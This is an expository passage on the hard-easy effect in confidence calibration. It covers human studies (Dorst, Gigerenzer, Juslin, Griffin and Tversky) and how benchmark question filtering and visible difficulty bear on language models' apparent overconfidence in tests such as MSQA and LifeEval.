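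Dorst argues that low accuracy is not itself a sign of irrationality, because accuracy on a two-choice test depends only on which answers people pick, whereas overconfidence is about how sure they are. As long as people generally feel surer of the answers that deserve more confidence, they will pick the same answers as a rational person. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a rational person would have noticed that the test was hard and given lower confidence.

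Dorst's own experiment has the same gap. About 200 Americans judged which of two large US cities had more people. On pairs that at least 75% of people got right, confidence was 84.7% and accuracy was 92.1%. On the other pairs, confidence was 75.1% and accuracy was 45.2%, which is worse than guessing. The slope is −0.80, but this is somewhat too steep because the same answers were used to sort the pairs and to score them.

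Dorst then simulated judges whose confidence was right on average. When the simulated answers were right or wrong independently of each other, accuracy almost never fell by chance as low as people's on the hard pairs, and only 183 of 8 million simulated tests scored 51.5% or less. Dorst therefore added "random misleadingness", which raised or lowered accuracy across a whole test, typically by 20 points, without changing the judge's confidence. When Dorst also added some noise to the confidence, the simulations came close to people's results.

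Random misleadingness is the same thing as hidden difficulty, so the simulations show that hidden difficulty could produce these results. They don't establish that it did, because people who ignored visible signs of difficulty could produce the same curves. Dorst also acknowledges choosing this model after seeing the data.

The argument also assumes that a person's evidence justifies a particular level of confidence, and that a researcher should adopt it. Dorst notes that Deference can fail if two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, or if a rational person can be unsure what the evidence justifies. But the argument doesn't require the judge's prior to match the test, an assumption Dorst criticises in several earlier models, including Moore and Healy's.

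### Whether to call it a bias

Juslin and colleagues grant that population regression is more genuine than measurement error but doubt that it reveals biased thinking. A popular theory is that people are overconfident because they search their memory for reasons to support the answer they have chosen. Juslin and colleagues ask whether people are then supposed to start searching for opposing reasons once accuracy passes 75%, where underconfidence begins.

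That is a good objection to this theory, but some biases do change direction, such as taking too little account of visible difficulty.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky took a stricter view in 1996. Dorst quotes them as saying that "subjective probability judgments should be calibrated", whatever the reason for the error. But this standard doesn't settle the two-topic case, because the judge in that case is calibrated over both topics together and miscalibrated on each.

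In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2015), 410 people played a game of solving anagrams at up to three levels of difficulty. A player who passed the first level could stop with €10 or go on. Passing the second level raised the prize to €14, and failing it cut the prize to €4. For someone who planned to stop after the second level and cared only about average winnings, going on was worthwhile only with at least a 60% chance of passing. A player who overestimated that chance could lose money, whether they had reasoned badly or had reasoned well but happened to see misleading evidence.

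Players were underconfident about the easy level and became overconfident as the anagrams got harder, often continuing until they failed. Levy-Garboua and colleagues explain this mostly by Bayesian learning from imperfect information. But they also found that players noticed differences in difficulty only when these were extremely obvious, and didn't realise that passing the second level would make success at the third more likely. At least the second of these errors was about information the players had.

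Someone who relies on a judge's confidence needs to know whether the error is predictable. A user who knows the results for the two topics can lower the judge's 75% to 60% on the hard topic and raise it to 90% on the easy one. If the judge learns the same results, the difficulty is no longer hidden, and the judge would be wrong to keep saying 75% on both topics.

### What a language model cannot know

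Difficulty is hidden from a language model if nothing in the prompt or in what the model learned in training indicates that its answer is likely to be wrong. The difficulty counts as visible if the model's internal calculations indicate a likely error, even if its stated confidence does not reflect it.

A model can sometimes tell that a fact is missing from its training data, but not always. Suppose a new census changes which of two cities is larger after a model's training has ended. If the model can't look the answer up, it will probably give the old one as confidently as before. Dorst has a human example, a student called Georgie whose teacher gave her an outdated textbook. Georgie gets many geography questions wrong because she is misinformed, not because she is irrational. By contrast, if the question mentions the new census, or is as plainly unknowable as the kiosk question in *Confidence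 Bench*, the model has reason to suspect that it doesn't know.

Wrong answer keys create a different problem, because a correct answer can be marked wrong. If these errors are spread evenly, they make the hard-easy slope shallower, because they add more apparent overconfidence on easy tests than on hard ones. Suppose 5% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong. A model that gets every question right will score 95%, while one that gets 40% right will score about 39%, since some of its wrong answers will match the wrong keys.

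Errors in the answer keys can produce the hard-easy effect if they are more common on one test than on another. Suppose a model is 90% confident and 90% correct on two tests, but the key is wrong for 1% of the questions on one and 15% on the other. The model will score about 89% on the first and 77% on the second, so it will appear well calibrated on the "easy" test and overconfident by 13 points on the "hard" one. Someone has to check the keys to correct this, because adding questions with the same error rate won't remove the gap.

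Misleading wording can hide a question's difficulty by pointing towards a wrong answer without giving the judge reason to be suspicious. Language models have probably seen many trick questions in training, however, and a model that recognises one has reason to be suspicious. The choice of questions can also mislead a judge, even when each question is fair. Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, describes a method that works on any rational judge. An experimenter takes a set of statements on which the judge is calibrated, secretly removes all the true ones, and asks how likely each remaining statement is to be true. The judge has no reason to change its answers, but none of the remaining statements it considers 80% likely are true.

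## How the questions were chosen

Dorst's experimenter, who secretly removes every true statement, is an extreme case, but a quiz writer can do something similar by accident. Questions with surprising answers make better quizzes, and sensible reasoning usually leads to the wrong answer on them. A quiz with too many such questions will make careful people look overconfident.

Around 1990, several psychologists built theories on this idea. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) presents the best known, and Peter Juslin published a similar one in 1993 and 1994. Reviewers call these theories ecological models because they explain confidence by how well people's knowledge fits the environment where they learned it.

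### Cues and the questions where they fail

Sometimes people know an answer or can deduce it. For example, someone who knows that Polish cars carry PL can deduce that a car with the letter P comes from Portugal rather than Poland. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, people are 100% confident in such answers, so memory errors add some overconfidence at the top of the scale.

More often, people have to infer the answer from a cue. Suppose they are asked which of two West German cities has more inhabitants. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the Bundesliga, the national league of the 18 best teams, since large cities are more likely to have one. The researchers checked this cue for the 1988/89 season, using all West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. When only one city in a pair had a team, that city was larger 91% of the time.

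In the theory, a person tries the best cue first. If only one city has a team, the person picks it, stops looking, and reports the cue's success rate, 91%, as their confidence. If both cities have a team, neither does, or the person isn't sure, the person tries the next cue, such as whether one city is a state capital or has a shorter licence plate code, as large cities usually do. If no cue helps, the person guesses and says 50%.

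The football cue doesn't help with Heidelberg and Bonn because neither city had a team in the league. The other cues on the researchers' list don't help either, until the person remembers that Bonn was the capital of West Germany. That cue applies only to pairs that include Bonn, and it isn't very reliable, since Bonn was well known to be a small capital.

The theory assumes that people have learned from experience roughly how often each cue works, which Gigerenzer and colleagues admit is bold. If they have, they are calibrated on questions drawn at random. Of 100 pairs that the football cue can settle, they get 91 right and are 91% confident in each answer.

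Now suppose a quiz writer prefers surprising questions and is three times as likely to use any given one of the nine exceptions as any given one of the 91 ordinary pairs. Exceptions then make up 27 of every 118 questions. Accuracy falls to 77% while confidence stays at 91%, for an overconfidence score of +14.

A real question of this kind is whether New York or Rome is farther north. Most people choose New York, but the answer is Rome. A question writer would be unlikely to use Berlin and Rome instead, because the answer is too obvious.

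The quiz writer has made the test harder without giving the person any reason to be less confident, because the cue points just as clearly to an answer in the exceptions as in the ordinary pairs. If this is why people look overconfident on hard tests, the hard-easy effect is not genuine in the sense used here.

### The experiments of 1991

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested the theory on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked a question about each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment used 97 new students, the same general-knowledge questions, and 210 pairs from a new random draw of 21 cities.

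| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
| Experiment 1, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Experiment 2, general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 |
| Experiment 2, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 |

Overconfidence almost disappeared when the researchers drew the questions at random, but neither a warning nor a prize reduced it. In the first experiment, the researchers warned half the students that people tend to be overconfident, and offered half of them the chance to win 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance.

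The near-zero scores call for some caution because 300 pairs made from 25 cities contain less information than 300 separate questions. Each city appears in 24 pairs, so badly misjudging the size of one city could have affected the students' answers on 8% of the test. The second experiment used a new draw of cities, which helps, but two draws are still few.

The researchers also tested whether the subject of the questions, rather than their selection, made the difference. From the 300 city pairs, they picked 50, each matched in difficulty to a general-knowledge question. The students were as overconfident on these 50 as they had been on general knowledge, so asking about cities does not in itself prevent overconfidence. But the researchers had picked these pairs because students did badly on them, so the same result would also be expected if difficulty itself causes overconfidence.

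### Whether the students knew the quiz was hard

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, their estimates were about one answer too low, even though their confidence in individual answers was nearly 14 points too high. On the city questions, their estimates were about nine answers too low.

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to what people compare the task with. People think of cities when they judge one answer about cities, but when they estimate how many answers they got right, they think of other quizzes they have taken, which tend to be tricky. The researchers take the accurate estimates on the general-knowledge questions as a sign that overconfident people can still recognize how hard a task is.

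If that is right, it counts against the view that the difficulty was hidden, because students who knew they would get only half the answers right could have lowered their confidence in each one.

The results on the city questions suggest that the students didn't really know how many questions they had got right. In the first experiment their estimates, converted to percentages, were about 51% for the general-knowledge questions and about 53% for the city questions. The true figures were 53% and 72%. They gave nearly the same estimate both times, and it happened to fit the harder set. In the second experiment, students who made estimates after every 50 questions did better. Their estimates rose from 52% to 63.5% as their accuracy rose from about 57% to 74.5%, so they noticed much, but not all, of the difference.

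A student may know that a quiz contains misleading questions without knowing which ones they are. In the second experiment, 67 of the 97 students estimated that some of their "100% confident" answers were wrong. In interviews afterwards, most said they had felt certain of each answer but knew that some would be wrong and couldn't tell which. They could still have lowered all of their ratings a little, as the instructions had in effect asked.

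### The objection that random questions are easier

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random questions were easier. The students had got 72% of the city questions right and 53% of the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect alone would predict more overconfidence on the second set. On this view, Gigerenzer's team had rediscovered the hard-easy effect without explaining it.

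Griffin and Tversky backed this up by having people compare US states. People got 68% right when comparing population, 51% for voting rate, and 49% for education level. Mean confidence was higher than accuracy on all three, and Griffin and Tversky concluded that this refuted the ecological theory.

Juslin and colleagues reply that tests this hard can't be fair. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone with 51% accuracy can be underconfident by one point at most, and someone with 49% accuracy can only be overconfident. Response noise also shifts results toward overconfidence, because it raises the average confidence reported for guesses.

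The ecological theory also covers only subjects that people know from experience, and few people have much experience comparing states by voting rate. This limit is reasonable, but if random questions produce overconfidence, the theory's defenders can say that the subject was unfamiliar. To prevent this, researchers would have to decide which subjects count as familiar before they see the results.

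Griffin and Tversky also had their own theory, which Tversky (1990) describes in *Decision Under Conflict*, a progress report to the US Air Force. It distinguishes the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, such as how warm a letter of recommendation sounds. Weight is how far the evidence can be trusted, such as how credible the letter's writer is. People pay a lot of attention to strength and too little to weight, so they are overconfident when strong evidence has little weight and underconfident when weak evidence has a lot of weight.

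Suppose that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but you don't know which side. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased towards heads by 1.5. If four tosses give four heads, the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and the right confidence is 84%. If 50 tosses give 28 heads and 22 tails, the six extra heads make the odds 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, and the right confidence is 92%. Someone who looks mainly at the proportion of heads will wrongly be surer after the four tosses than after the 50.

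Griffin and Tversky found this pattern in experiments with samples like these. They also had people play a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. The players predicted their own choices and those of someone they had briefly met. They were overconfident in their predictions about the other person and slightly underconfident in those about themselves. Tversky's final report on the same grant, *Decision Under Conflict* (1992), says that the theory can also explain why overconfidence depends on the difficulty of the question. A hard question would be one on which people have a strong impression based on little evidence.

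With coins, people can see how many tosses there were, so anyone who neglects the number is misusing available information. Such neglect would produce a genuine hard-easy effect. With general-knowledge questions, though, people may have no way of telling how reliable an impression is. Tversky conceded in 1990 that real-life evidence often can't be readily divided into strength and weight, though he thought the distinction still applied. The coin experiments show that people can neglect the weight of evidence even when they can see it, but they don't measure how much of the overconfidence on quizzes comes from this neglect.

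Difficulty also can't be the only thing that affects overconfidence, because harder questions sometimes produce less of it. In an experiment by Ronis and Yates (1987), people answered general-knowledge questions and predicted the results of basketball games. They got fewer predictions right but were less overconfident about them in all three response formats tested. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that nobody could have picked the games for their surprising results, because the games hadn't been played yet.

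Gigerenzer and colleagues also cite Keren (1988), who had people identify letters shown for a shorter or longer time. Accuracy was 63.5% for the short displays and 77.2% for the long ones, but the overconfidence score was close to zero for both. However, people were considerably underconfident when they judged rings with a large gap. This result doesn't fit the theory of Gigerenzer and colleagues, who say they can't explain it.

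### Matching the tests for difficulty

The 1991 experiments compared only two kinds of test at a time, so selection and difficulty changed together. By 1998, there were enough studies to separate them. Juslin and colleagues collected 130 results from two-answer tests of general knowledge, each result from a different group of people. They counted 35 of the tests as representative samples because the original researchers had defined a population, such as all the countries in the world, and drawn from it at random. They counted the other 95 as selected, including any whose origin the study didn't describe. Some of the undescribed tests may have been close to random, which would make the difference between representative and selected tests look smaller than it is.

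| | 95 selected samples | 35 representative samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence score | +9 | +1 |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 10 | 3 |

The ecological models had predicted equal confidence and lower accuracy on selected questions, and the review found both. But people who paid no attention to difficulty would produce the same averages, so these figures don't settle the argument with Griffin and Tversky.

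Juslin and colleagues compared representative and selected samples of questions that were equally difficult. They matched each of the 12 representative samples with less than 70% correct answers to every selected sample with the same accuracy, which gave 29 selected samples. Accuracy averaged 65% in both groups. The overconfidence score was +10 for the selected samples and +5 for the representative ones, each with a margin of error of two points.

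At the same accuracy, people were about 75% confident on the selected questions and 70% confident on the random ones, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The gap makes sense if selected tests contain more questions on which a usually reliable cue points to the wrong answer, because people feel sure of those answers. Random questions with the same accuracy would include more on which people know they are guessing.

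Chance probably didn't create this gap. Random samples average 72% correct, so those with 65% scored low partly by chance, which also raised their overconfidence scores. Without this effect, their overconfidence would be below +5 and the gap would be wider.

In the same comparison, overconfidence on hard tests was still +5 points when the questions were randomly selected. Juslin and colleagues estimated that noise at the ends of the scale produces a slope of −0.22, which would account for about two of the five points. Chance could explain some of the rest.

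Selection seems to explain about a quarter of the hard-easy slope on selected tests, though the margins of error are wide enough that the true share could be much larger or close to nothing. Across all 130 results, the regression slope is −0.72 for the selected samples and −0.53 for the representative ones. At 50% correct, the lines predict scores of +20 for the selected samples and +12 for the representative ones. The gap shrinks to about five points at 65% correct and disappears at about 86%.

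Selection matters more for the average level of overconfidence. Overconfidence is eight points higher in the selected samples than in the representative ones, and accuracy is eight points lower. On the line for representative samples, an eight-point drop in accuracy corresponds to a rise in overconfidence of 0.53 × 8, or about four points. Difficulty therefore accounts for about half of the eight-point gap in overconfidence. The other half is the difference that selection makes between samples of equal difficulty.

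Even a comparison matched for difficulty may understate the role of selection. If the ecological models are right, the selected tests are harder because someone picked questions on which cues point to the wrong answer, so the matching removes part of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

Comparing existing studies also can't rule out other differences between the groups of tests. Random samples usually need a clearly defined population, such as cities or countries, while selected quizzes often mix topics. About half the representative samples (17 of 35) came from the reviewers' own laboratory, which had a theory to defend. Many of the representative samples used Swedish participants, but Juslin and colleagues found that the difference held for both Swedes and non-Swedes. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which the same people answer random and selected questions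 from one population.

### Benchmarks that keep the failures

People who write quizzes may favour trick questions without noticing. Developers of AI benchmarks often look for failures on purpose, because a test that models already pass is little use for measuring progress. Humanity's Last Exam tried its candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. SimpleQA collected questions intended to make GPT-4 answer wrongly. The studies of language models described earlier use both as "hard" tests.

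This kind of filter can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose a model's confidence on a large pool of questions is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and it is calibrated at every level, so it gets half the questions right. The developers then keep only the questions it got wrong.

The questions that remain are mostly ones on which the model had low confidence, since it fails 90% of the questions it rates at 10% and only 10% of those it rates at 90%. If c is the model's confidence, a question survives with probability 1 − c, so mean confidence on the surviving questions is

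average of c(1 − c) ÷ average of (1 − c) = (1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3

The model's result on the finished test depends on why it got the questions wrong before. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, it will get every question wrong again. Its confidence is 33% and its accuracy is 0%, so it looks overconfident by 33 points. But if each attempt is a fresh draw, with probability c of being right regardless of the last attempt, its accuracy will be 33%. It will then show no overconfidence, even though the test contains only questions it got wrong before.

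Fresh draws help only if the model's confidence on each question matches its chance of answering that question correctly. A model whose chances are also spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but which reports 50% confidence on every question, is calibrated on the whole pool because it gets half the questions right. On the questions it once failed, its confidence is still 50%, but its accuracy on a fresh draw is 33%.

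| What the model knows | What it does on a second attempt | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its chance on each question | Repeats its answer | 33% | 0% | +33 |
| Its chance on each question | Draws a new answer | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Only its average chance | Repeats its answer | 50% | 0% | +50 |
| Only its average chance | Draws a new answer | 50% | 33% | +17 |

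All four models are calibrated on the unfiltered pool. Suppose a researcher used that pool as the easy test and the filtered one as the hard test. The model in the top row would go from a score of 0 at 50% accuracy to +33 at 0% accuracy, a hard-easy slope of −0.67. This is steeper than the slope in the early human experiments, and it comes entirely from the filter. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't reduce it. A filter that kept only the questions the model got right would instead make the model look underconfident by 33 points if it gave the same answers again.

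Real models fall somewhere between repeating their answers and drawing new ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, gave three different wrong dates. These were in a sense fresh draws, but with so many possible dates, a new guess has almost no chance of being right. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, but never 1, the correct answer. A model can therefore change its answer often and still be wrong nearly every time. How far the filter distorts its score depends on how often it gets the question right on a new attempt, compared with the confidence it gives, and not on how much its answers vary.

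They also argue that if 20% of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, appear only once in a model's training text, then after its initial training the model should invent wrong answers to at least 20% of questions about such facts. Developers who look for failures are therefore likely to collect many of these questions. This explains why the test is hard, but a model that can recognise that a fact is obscure, such as a stranger's birthday, should still give its answer much less than 95% confidence.

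### Which models a filter should affect most

If the filter causes the overconfidence, it should affect the models used for filtering more than others. Suppose another model gives the same answer as the filtering model on some share of the questions, and on the rest answers independently and is right as often as its confidence implies. In the evenly spread example, its overconfidence score would be a third of that share. A closely related model that gives the same answer on 80% of the questions would score about +27, a distantly related one that does so on 30% would score +10, and one that shares no mistakes with the filtering model would score zero.

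*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 languages, provides some data on later models. While building it, the developers ran GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and a Doubao model five times on each candidate question. Human reviewers re-examined any question answered correctly in more than three runs and could revise it, replace it or label it as easier. This filter is milder than rejecting every question a model can answer, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have introduced selection effects.

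They then tested 21 models and reported expected calibration error (ECE) for some of them:

| Model | Relative among the screening models | Accuracy in the main test | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 | 44.5% | 34.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 67.9% | 39.1 points |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | Doubao | 38.3% | 56.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3 | 39.0% | 58.9 points |
| Qwen3-Next | None | 24.9% | 68.2 points |

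The results don't support the prediction. The three models related to the screening models have an average ECE of 50 points, compared with 54 for the two unrelated models. The best-calibrated model in the table is a relative of GPT-5, and the worst-calibrated is one of the unrelated models.

With only five models, this is weak evidence against the prediction. The models differ in general ability and in how they report confidence, and either difference could hide a modest effect of the filter. "Unrelated" models may also share many mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same text.

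The accuracy and ECE figures may also come from different tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 67.9% of the time in the main test, so overconfidence could account for at most 32.1 points of its 39.1-point ECE. Either it was also underconfident on many answers, or the calibration test used harder questions. The second explanation is plausible, because DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 18.5% in the researchers' experiment with web search, less than half its accuracy in the main test.

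GPT-5.2 ranked seventh on SimpleQA but third on MSQA among the models that Chen and colleagues compared. This difference may not come from how the questions were filtered. SimpleQA's developers aimed their questions at an earlier OpenAI model, which could have put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage, but GPT-5 helped to screen MSQA, so GPT-5.2 should have been at a disadvantage there too. The tests also cover different languages and subjects, which could easily change the ranking.

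Suppose a model is calibrated on the original pool of questions, so that when it says 90%, it is right nine times for every time it is wrong. For filtering to lower its accuracy at that level to 50% on the finished test, the developers would have to keep the questions it got wrong at nine times the rate of those it got right. To lower its accuracy to 20%, or four wrong answers for each right one, they would have to keep them at 36 times the rate.

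On MSQA, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when their stated confidence was above 90%. For filtering to make well-calibrated models look this overconfident, it would have to keep the questions they got wrong at least nine times as often as the ones they got right, and far more often for the worst models. A strict filter could have this effect on the model used to do the filtering, but a mild one seems unlikely to have it on most of the models tested, including unrelated ones. Much of this overconfidence is therefore probably real.

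The same calculation gives a much smaller figure for people. If everyone gave the average confidence of 73% on every question, the quiz writers in the review by Juslin and colleagues could have brought accuracy down to 64% by favouring questions that people get wrong by a factor of only about 1.5. Ordinary carelessness in choosing questions could produce a bias of that size.

GPT-4o's results on SimpleQA fall in between. Chhikara's figures imply about 80% confidence and 35% accuracy, which would require a factor of about seven. A factor of this size is possible because GPT-4o is a close successor of the model that SimpleQA's developers were trying to catch out. Chhikara's results therefore can't show how much of GPT-4o's overconfidence comes from the model and how much from the choice of questions.

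Models can sometimes detect that filtered questions are difficult. On MSQA, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer in 38.8% of its attempts and gave a wrong answer in 21.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 declined in 17.8% and was wrong in 34.1%. Wrong answers therefore fell by 12.4 points and right answers by 8.6. If the newer model had made its additional 21 points of refusals at random among the questions the older model attempted, wrong answers would have fallen by only about 8.7 points. The newer model seems to have had some ability to detect which answers it was likely to get wrong, even on questions that people had chosen partly because models fail them.

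## Language models when difficulty is visible

Nobody selected the questions in the lifespan test for being ones that models got wrong, so that kind of selection can't explain the results. The test, which Michael and colleagues call LifeEval, has 808 questions that combine two sexes, four margins of error (1, 5, 10 and 20 years) and about a hundred starting ages. The model reasons in writing before it gives its guess and its confidence.

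The true probability comes from the US Social Security life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age for people who reach it. Suppose a man has lived at least 25 years, the model guesses that he will die at 78, and the margin is five years. For each age from 73 to 83, the researchers multiply the chance that a 25-year-old man reaches it by the chance that he then dies at that age. The sum of these eleven products is the probability that the guess is within the margin.

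Some questions are harder than others no matter what one guesses, so the researchers define difficulty as 1 minus the success probability of the best possible guess, which averages 56.8% over all the questions. In the opening example, average confidence rose only from 34.2% to 80.5% between the one-year and twenty-year margins, while the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

### Two groups of models

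The models behind these averages differ greatly. The slopes below are on difficulty, so a positive slope indicates a hard-easy effect. The last column gives the share of answers in which the model clearly used figures from the life tables.

| Model | Marketed as | Confidence | Accuracy | Slope on difficulty | Clear use of the tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 | 71.5% |
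| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.782 | 0.7% |
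| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 | 0.0% |

The mean slope is 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Average accuracy differs by 82 points between the one-year and twenty-year margins. At these slopes, the overconfidence score changes over that range by about 14 points for reasoning models and about 60 for chat models.

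A slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averages about 80% however difficult the question is. If a guess has an 80% chance of being within one year and also an 80% chance of being within twenty, the person has almost no chance of dying between two and twenty years away from the guess, which is clearly wrong even without checking a life table.

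The chat and reasoning labels don't quite match the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash is in the chat group, but its slope is typical of the reasoning group, and it solved the logic puzzles about as well as the best reasoning models. Moving it to the reasoning group raises the chat group's average slope to 0.84 and leaves the reasoning group's at 0.17. No model has a slope between 0.33 and 0.60.

### What the design rules out

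LifeEval's design rules out sampling error in accuracy and the selection of failures, and the stated margin makes most of the difficulty visible.

Noise could still produce some slope, however, because the scale has ends. If models' reports were as noisy as people's, with errors of about 14 points, confidence would average about 2 points too high where the true probability is 9.6% and about 2.5 points too low where it is 92%. This would produce a slope of about 0.05. The effect would be somewhat stronger for very old people, whose deaths are almost certain to fall within a twenty-year margin. It could therefore explain all of DeepSeek-R1's slope and much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but very little of the slopes above 0.6. This estimate is generous, because the noise measured in models from one run to the next is much smaller than 14 points.

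Poor guesses could also distort the slopes, because difficulty is based on the best possible guess, while the score is based on the model's own guess. Most models' average scores were within 4 points of the best possible. If this shortfall grew steadily from zero on the hardest questions to twice its average on the easiest, it would change their slopes by less than 0.1. Llama 3.1 8B fell short by 8 points, so its slope is less certain.

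A model might also misjudge how much lifespans vary. It would be overconfident at every margin if it underestimated the variation, and underconfident at every margin if it overestimated it. Neither mistake would lead it to give a confidence of 80% throughout, which is far too high for a margin of one year and too low for twenty.

Some models had probably seen the life tables in training. Michael and colleagues searched all 8,261 answers for signs of the tables and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the strength of the evidence, which it rated strong in 22% of answers. Most of these answers came from models with small slopes, so part of their apparent skill may be recall. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of only 0.18 and almost never showed clear use of the tables.

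When the researchers kept only the answers with no sign of the tables, the mean slopes were 0.20 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. The mean for reasoning models is uncertain, because DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had only 35 to 45 such answers each, and o3's slope rose to 0.41. But knowing the tables should help a model match its confidence to the difficulty, so exposure could hide a hard-easy effect but probably not create one.

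The prompt is a more serious concern. It describes confidence both as the probability that "your answer is correct" and as the probability that the true age falls in the range. A model that followed the first description might report its confidence in its guess and ignore the margin. This would still be a mistake, because the question asks how certain the model is of being within the margin, but it would partly be a mistake in reading the prompt.

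LifeEval is also a single narrow task on which a model can calculate the answer, so good results there don't necessarily carry over to other tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7's confidence followed the margin well on LifeEval, but on the logic puzzles its accuracy was 56 points lower than on the reading questions and its confidence was only 3 points lower.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) gives some support for the wider pattern, using a task that reverses LifeEval. It had models estimate quantities and give a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. As the requested probability rose, the share of ranges containing the true value often levelled off well below it. The models adjusted the range too little when the required confidence changed, whereas many models in LifeEval adjust their confidence too little when the range changes.

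### Is it regression to the mean?

Michael and colleagues attribute the human effect to regression to the mean and explain the models' effect in much the same way. They say that confidence is "a noisy signal of accuracy".

If "noisy" means random variation in reports, LifeEval is evidence against this explanation. Sorting questions by difficulty produces regression to the mean when the measure of difficulty depends partly on luck, which it doesn't in LifeEval. Random errors in confidence also largely cancel out when averaged over many questions. A model that believes its chance of being right is 10%, and reports anything from 0% to 20% with equal probability, still averages 10%. It would average 34% only if its errors were upward on average.

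"Noisy" could instead mean that the model has only an unreliable impression of how hard a question is. Shrinking its estimates towards an average would then make sense, as in Moore and Healy's theory. A model that knows little about lifespans might reasonably do this to some extent. But a slope of 0.9 would be rational only if that impression were nearly useless, and the question states the most important part of the difficulty exactly.

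The remaining possibility is that confidence is only loosely related to accuracy. This is true of the chat models, whose confidence had an average correlation of 0.48 with the true probability, compared with 0.94 for the reasoning models. But that loose relation also needs explaining. Regression to the mean may be enough to explain the smallest slopes in the table, but the large ones look like a real effect, at least on this task.

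### Lower confidence and better-matched confidence

A model can become less overconfident without its confidence tracking difficulty any better. Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions right on a hard test and 90% on an easy one. The table shows its original confidence and two ways that confidence could change.

| | Confidence on the hard test | Confidence on the easy test | Overconfidence scores | Hard-easy slope |
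| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 75% | 85% | +35 and −5 | −0.8 |
| 20 points lower everywhere | 55% | 65% | +15 and −25 | −0.8 |
| Lower on the hard test only | 50% | 85% | +10 and −5 | −0.3 |

Lowering confidence everywhere improves calibration on the hard test and worsens it on the easy one. It also moves the point where overconfidence changes to underconfidence. However, only the last change makes the slope shallower.

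*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tested a method that might do either. In its ten-question quizzes, models estimated their score either along with their answers or in a separate prompt, which the researchers call answer-free confidence estimation. These are the expected calibration errors (ECE), averaged over physics, chemistry and biology:

| Model | When it gives the estimate | School | College | Expert |
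| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | With its answers | 10 | 16 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | Separately | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | With its answers | 35 | 31 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Separately | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| Llama 3 70B | With its answers | 16 | 20 | 39 |
| Llama 3 70B | Separately | 14 | 13 | 17 |

Errors on the expert questions fell a great deal in all three models. The researchers report that confidence was generally lower with the separate prompt, but that it followed accuracy clearly better only in GPT-4o. In the other two models, it stayed relatively flat. The lower confidence worsened calibration on college biology, where Llama 3 and Claude 3 got about 90% of the questions right and their ECE rose to 17 points. Overconfidence can account for at most 10 or 11 of those points, so the models must have been underconfident on some of the quizzes.

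The published figures suggest that Llama 3 also became more sensitive to difficulty. In the quiz format, its accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 80% on school and college questions in both physics and chemistry, as they would if it estimated eight out of ten every time. Assuming its calibration errors in physics were all overconfidence, moving the estimate to a separate prompt lowered its confidence from 80% to 77% on school questions, but from 81% to 51% on expert ones.

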